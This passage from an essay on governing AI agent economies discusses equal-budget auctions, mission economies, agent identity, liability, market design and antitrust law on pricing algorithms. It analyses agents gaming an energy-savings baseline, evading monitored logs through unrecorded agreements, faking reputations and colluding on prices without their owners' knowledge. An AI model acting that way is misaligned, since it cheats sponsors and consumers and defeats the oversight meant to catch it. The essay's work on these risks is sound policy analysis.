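| Designed | *The Crash*, a simulation with invented money | Project Deal, where agents traded real goods |
| Emergent | Agent markets that people find impractical to trade with | Pricing and shopping agents on retail websites |

Tomašev and colleagues expect a large, highly permeable agent economy to emerge on its own unless someone intervenes. They think its most serious danger may be that agents displace human workers and widen inequality. A crisis among agents could also spread to people. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which automated trading probably made worse, about $1 trillion in value disappeared within 15 minutes, according to Hadfield and Koh.

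Agents completely isolated from the human economy would be of little use to their owners, since they couldn't buy things like train tickets. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest partial barriers, such as giving agents a separate currency that people can exchange for ordinary money only under supervision.

Even partial isolation is hard to achieve, because a market's permeability depends on what everyone in it does. Suppose ten firms run agents in a sealed market. A firm that connects its agents to outside customers earns 3, but the added risk of a crash costs each of the ten firms 0.5. Whatever the others do, a firm gains 2.5 by connecting. If all ten connect, each earns 3 and loses 5, so they are all worse off than if none had. Isolation has the same incentive problem as the crowded server. The ten firms could sign a contract with fines, but an eleventh firm that hadn't signed could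 still connect. The people outside who would suffer in a crash also have no say in the contract.

### An auction with equal budgets

Agents that serve different people will compete for shared resources, and the richest people may get most of those resources. Tomašev and colleagues propose an auction, based on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which everyone starts with the same amount of a special currency.

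Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each receive 100 credits. Their agents bid for 10 hours of fast computing and 10 searches of a private database. Ana and Ben value an hour at 3 and a search at 1, while Cara values an hour at 1 and a search at 2. If an hour and a search each cost 10 credits, Ana's and Ben's agents want 20 hours between them, but only 10 are available. The price of an hour rises until it reaches 20, and the price of a search stays at 10.

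| User | Purchase | Value to the user | Value to the user of the other purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 hours | 15 | 10 |
| Ben | 5 hours | 15 | 10 |
| Cara | 10 searches | 20 | 5 |

None of the three would rather have what someone else bought, so the outcome passes what Dworkin called the *envy test*. All three also do better than they would with an equal third of everything, which would be worth 13.3 each to Ana and Ben and 10 to Cara.

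The auction equalises budgets, but not what people can do with them. Suppose Ben's agent needs two hours for a job that Ana's agent finishes in one. With five hours each, Ana gets five jobs done and Ben gets 2.5. For both to get the same number done, Ben would need twice as many hours as Ana, and their total would fall from 7.5 jobs to 6.7. Giving all ten hours to Ana would produce ten jobs. Economists call the welfare that a group gives up to meet a standard of fairness the *price of fairness*. Here it is 2.5 jobs for equal budgets and 3.3 for equal results.

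A weak agent may also bid badly. If Ben's agent misunderstood him and spent half his credits on searches, both prices would settle at 15. Ben would get 3⅓ hours and 3⅓ searches, worth 13.3 to him. Ana would get 6⅔ hours, a bundle that Ben would value at 20 and had enough credits to buy. This danger is realistic because the agents in Anthropic's book exchange often misjudged their owners' tastes.

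People without agents get nothing unless someone bids on their behalf. If users can sell credits for dollars, budgets become unequal as soon as someone sells.

### Paying for a shared mission

Tomašev and colleagues also propose *mission economies*, in which agents earn currency for progress towards a goal that the public has agreed on. A mission's sponsor supplies a G and pays for improvements in it, which brings part of a designed economy into an open market. Owners can still stay out. Possible pilot projects include running a university's energy grid or sharing water among farms.

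The sponsor has to measure progress, so it again relies on a proxy that agents can exploit. Suppose a university pays each building's agent one credit for every kilowatt-hour it saves compared with the building's usual consumption. An agent can run the heating needlessly for a month to raise that baseline from 100 kilowatt-hours to 130. It can then return to using 100 and collect 30 credits without having saved any energy.

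Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that mission-oriented policy has yet to succeed in many areas where people have proposed it. Its critics say that it oversimplifies complex problems and lets officials pick winners. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents may be easier to coordinate than people, but better coordination doesn't help if the goal is wrong.

### Names and reputations

Legal identity is an institution people had to create. Hadfield and Koh recount that China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames partly to collect taxes. A modern firm has to register before it can sue or be sued. AI agents have no comparable system.

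Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each agent a *decentralised identifier*, a lasting digital name that its owner controls with cryptographic keys and can use on any platform. This prevents one agent from impersonating another, but an owner can still create many names, and the simplest kind requires no registration. If Ana entered the auction under two names, she would have 200 credits. The price of an hour would rise to 30 credits, and she would get 6⅔ hours to Ben's 3⅓.

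The proposed defence is *proof of personhood*, evidence that each account belongs to a different person. Some systems scan people's irises, and others rely on verified users to vouch for newcomers. An owner could still pay other people to lend their credentials. Proof of personhood also doesn't help with companies, which may have good reasons to run thousands of agents.

Lasting names let sellers build reputations, which address the market for lemons, where buyers can't judge quality. After each sale, a marketplace could sign a digital certificate that the seller keeps and later buyers can check. Suppose a seller earns $1,000 from each honest sale and expects 50 more. It won't cheat one buyer out of $15,000 if that would end its business, because it would lose $50,000 in future earnings. But the threat of losing future sales doesn't deter a seller that is about to leave, or one that can start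 again under a new name, like the false sellers in *Agent Bazaar*. Requiring a large deposit from every new seller would deter such fraud, but it would also keep out honest newcomers.

Sellers can also certify fake sales to each other, or show buyers only their good certificates. An owner may replace the model behind a trusted name with a cheaper one. Longer records don't always help. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by the economist Harry Pei in which agents can manipulate their records. In that model, cooperation always breaks down if the agents are long-lived, but sometimes survives if they stay for a medium length of time.

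Reputation also conflicts with privacy. Tomašev and colleagues recommend *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let an agent prove, for example, that it can afford a purchase without revealing its budget. They also want the proofs to make an agent's transactions hard to link, but a reputation consists of linked transactions. An agent might be able to prove that its rating is above 0.9 without giving its name. That would be enough for a buyer, but an investigator looking for a cartel needs to know who made which sales.

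### Who answers for an agent?

If an agent causes damage and nobody knows who deployed it, the victim has no one to sue. Hadfield and Koh describe two solutions. The first is to register every agent to a person or company that is liable for everything it does. But courts rarely hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an owner who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may foresee little of what it will do. Owners could also register their agents to a shell company with no money to avoid paying damages.

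The second option is to make the agent a legal person, like a corporation, with assets that a court can seize. Suppose an agent holds $500 and causes $20,000 of damage. If only the agent is liable, the victim recovers $500, and owners have a reason to keep few assets in their agents' names. Requiring insurance, as many countries do for drivers, would reduce this problem.

Tomašev and colleagues add that some harm comes from many agents acting together, with no single one clearly to blame. They propose treating such a group as one accountable entity. The victim would then not have to find the guilty agent, but somebody would still have to decide which agents belong to the group and who pays.

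All these solutions need reliable records. Tomašev and colleagues propose a tamper-proof log of agents' actions, with three levels of supervision. AI overseers would watch the market in real time, automated adjudicators could freeze suspicious accounts, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. Speed is the main advantage, because no human could stop a crash that takes seconds. But agents could avoid detection by making agreements outside the monitored market, and a log can't show an agreement that they never put into words.

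### Contracts and open code

Enforceable contracts address externalities and broken promises. A *smart contract*, a program that holds the parties' deposits and pays them out automatically, can enforce a fine without a court. But it can respond only to what it can detect, such as whether a report arrived, and not to whether the report is any good. Like any contract, it will also be incomplete. Hadfield and Koh point out that people fill the gaps with informal understandings, which they honour because they value future business, and that nobody yet knows how to give agents a similar ability.

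Agents that can read each other's code may be able to cooperate without a fine. Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which they each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Each owner submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise, so both agents cooperate. An owner who submits a different program gets at most 1, because the other program defects. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium* in 2004. It fails if an owner can show one program and run another, so a trusted platform would have to run both. Two sellers could use the same method to keep prices high.

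### Trading rules that a computer can check

A market's own rules can reward bad behaviour. *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) proposes writing these rules in a precise mathematical form. It focuses on the *market core*, which determines how orders enter, which have priority and how they match. A proof can cover every sequence of orders, while a simulation tests only some. It could establish, for instance, that the market never leaves a bid of 10 and an offer of 9 both unmatched.

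A market can pass such checks and still encourage harmful tactics. Suppose a seller offers a share at 100, and then news arrives that makes it worth 101. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, so an agent that is a millisecond faster than the seller can buy the share before the seller withdraws the offer. The exchange has followed its rules, but every trader has a reason to spend money on speed.

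A *frequent batch auction* collects the orders that arrive within a short interval and treats them as simultaneous. If several buyers want the share, they have to outbid one another, and the price rises towards 101. Being a millisecond faster is worth much less. Inverso and colleagues note, as a drawback, that prices adjust less continuously.

Neither design prevents collusion. If five sellers agree to ask 15 for something that costs them 10, every order is still valid. Inverso and colleagues accept that such tactics depend on how agents respond to the rules, so designers can't simply rule them out as they can an unmatched bid. They propose a research programme but don't test it on AI agents. The programme is most promising for preventing errors and races for speed, and the law is still needed to deal with cartels.

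### Who is liable when pricing agents collude?

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Charging the same price as a rival does not by itself violate it. In July 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this law to pricing software in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* Hotel guests in Atlantic City claimed that competing casino-hotels sent their confidential prices and occupancy figures to the same program. The program combined the data and recommended room rates, which the hotels allegedly charged 90% of the time.

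American courts compare such arrangements to a wheel in which the software is the hub, the hotels are the spokes, and an agreement among the hotels is the rim. A lower court had dismissed the case because it saw no such agreement, but the Third Circuit found the guests' account plausible enough to proceed. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), that court is the first federal appeals court to let such a claim go forward. Another appeals court had rejected a similar claim about hotels in Las Vegas less than a year earlier. The Third Circuit's ruling doesn't establish that the hotels colluded, and in a criminal case the government would have to prove an agreement beyond a reasonable doubt.

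According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), courts seem to be converging on a test of whether competitors pooled confidential information. Agents that only watch public prices would pass this test, even if they kept prices as high as a cartel would.

No court has settled what happens when agents reach an agreement by themselves. Glad, the head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, described the department's approach in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. He argued that intent lies in a person's decision to contribute to a system and rely on it, whoever or whatever wrote the code. An executive who knowingly uses an agent to coordinate with competitors would be as guilty as one who telephones them. Engineers and product managers may also be personally liable. Glad stressed that he was not making new law.

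Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation, even without a formal agreement. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, an online booking system told travel agencies that it was capping their discounts at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm can't escape liability by blaming its algorithm. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the Commission is conducting a large exercise on pricing algorithms and is preparing at least one case.

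Applied to agents, these rules would probably work as follows.

| Conduct | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Owners tell their agents to fix prices together | Owners liable; individuals can go to prison | Owners liable |
| Agents pool confidential data through shared software | Owners liable if they understood and accepted the arrangement | Owners probably liable |
| Agents agree on prices without their owners' knowledge | Unsettled | Owners probably liable, but untested |
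| Agents match public prices without any contact | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |

The software's supplier may be liable too. Cendyn, which sold the hotels their program, is a defendant in the Atlantic City case. The agent can't be liable, because it isn't a legal person.

The third row describes what Anthropic's sellers did when they could exchange private messages. If owners are liable only for what they know about, they have a reason not to read their agents' messages. Holding them responsible for any agreement their agents make would remove that reason. A column in Mint warns that the existing doctrine may already apply too broadly. That risk would be greatest in the fourth row, because a law against matching prices would also punish a shop that matches a rival's discount.

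### Design the rules now, or let the law adapt?

Tomašev and colleagues want to design these rules before the agent economy grows. Once thousands of firms have connected their agents to ordinary markets, each will resist disconnecting. Early advantages may also compound, because an owner with a better agent wins better deals and can then afford an even better one. Courts act after the harm is done, and they can take years. The hotel case was filed in 2023, and three years later an appeals court had decided only that it could continue.

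Others argue that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules. A rule based on how today's models behave could soon protect buyers from a danger that no longer exists. Compulsory registration may favour large companies, which can easily afford it. Existing law also covers new technology without naming it. Glad maintains that using software doesn't change the ban on collusion, and he expects automated pricing to leave more evidence than secret meetings did, since every query and bid creates a record.

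Existing remedies can also be specific. In November 2025, the rental-pricing company RealPage accepted a settlement that lets its software use landlords' data only when the data is at least a year old. This removes the confidential information that could support collusion, but doesn't ban the software. The overall legal framework, however, changes slowly. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the US authorities are now revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they last issued in 2000.

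The case for acting early is strongest for identity and record-keeping. Courts can't apply existing law unless they can find out who deployed an agent and what it did, and they may be unable to do that later if nobody kept records at the time. The case is weaker for special currencies, mission payments and licences, because a bad choice could do harm and be hard to undo. Tomašev and colleagues recommend testing their proposals in small supervised pilots. A university that tried its energy market for a year would soon learn whether the buildings' agents were inflating their usual consumption, and it could change the formula before a city copied it.
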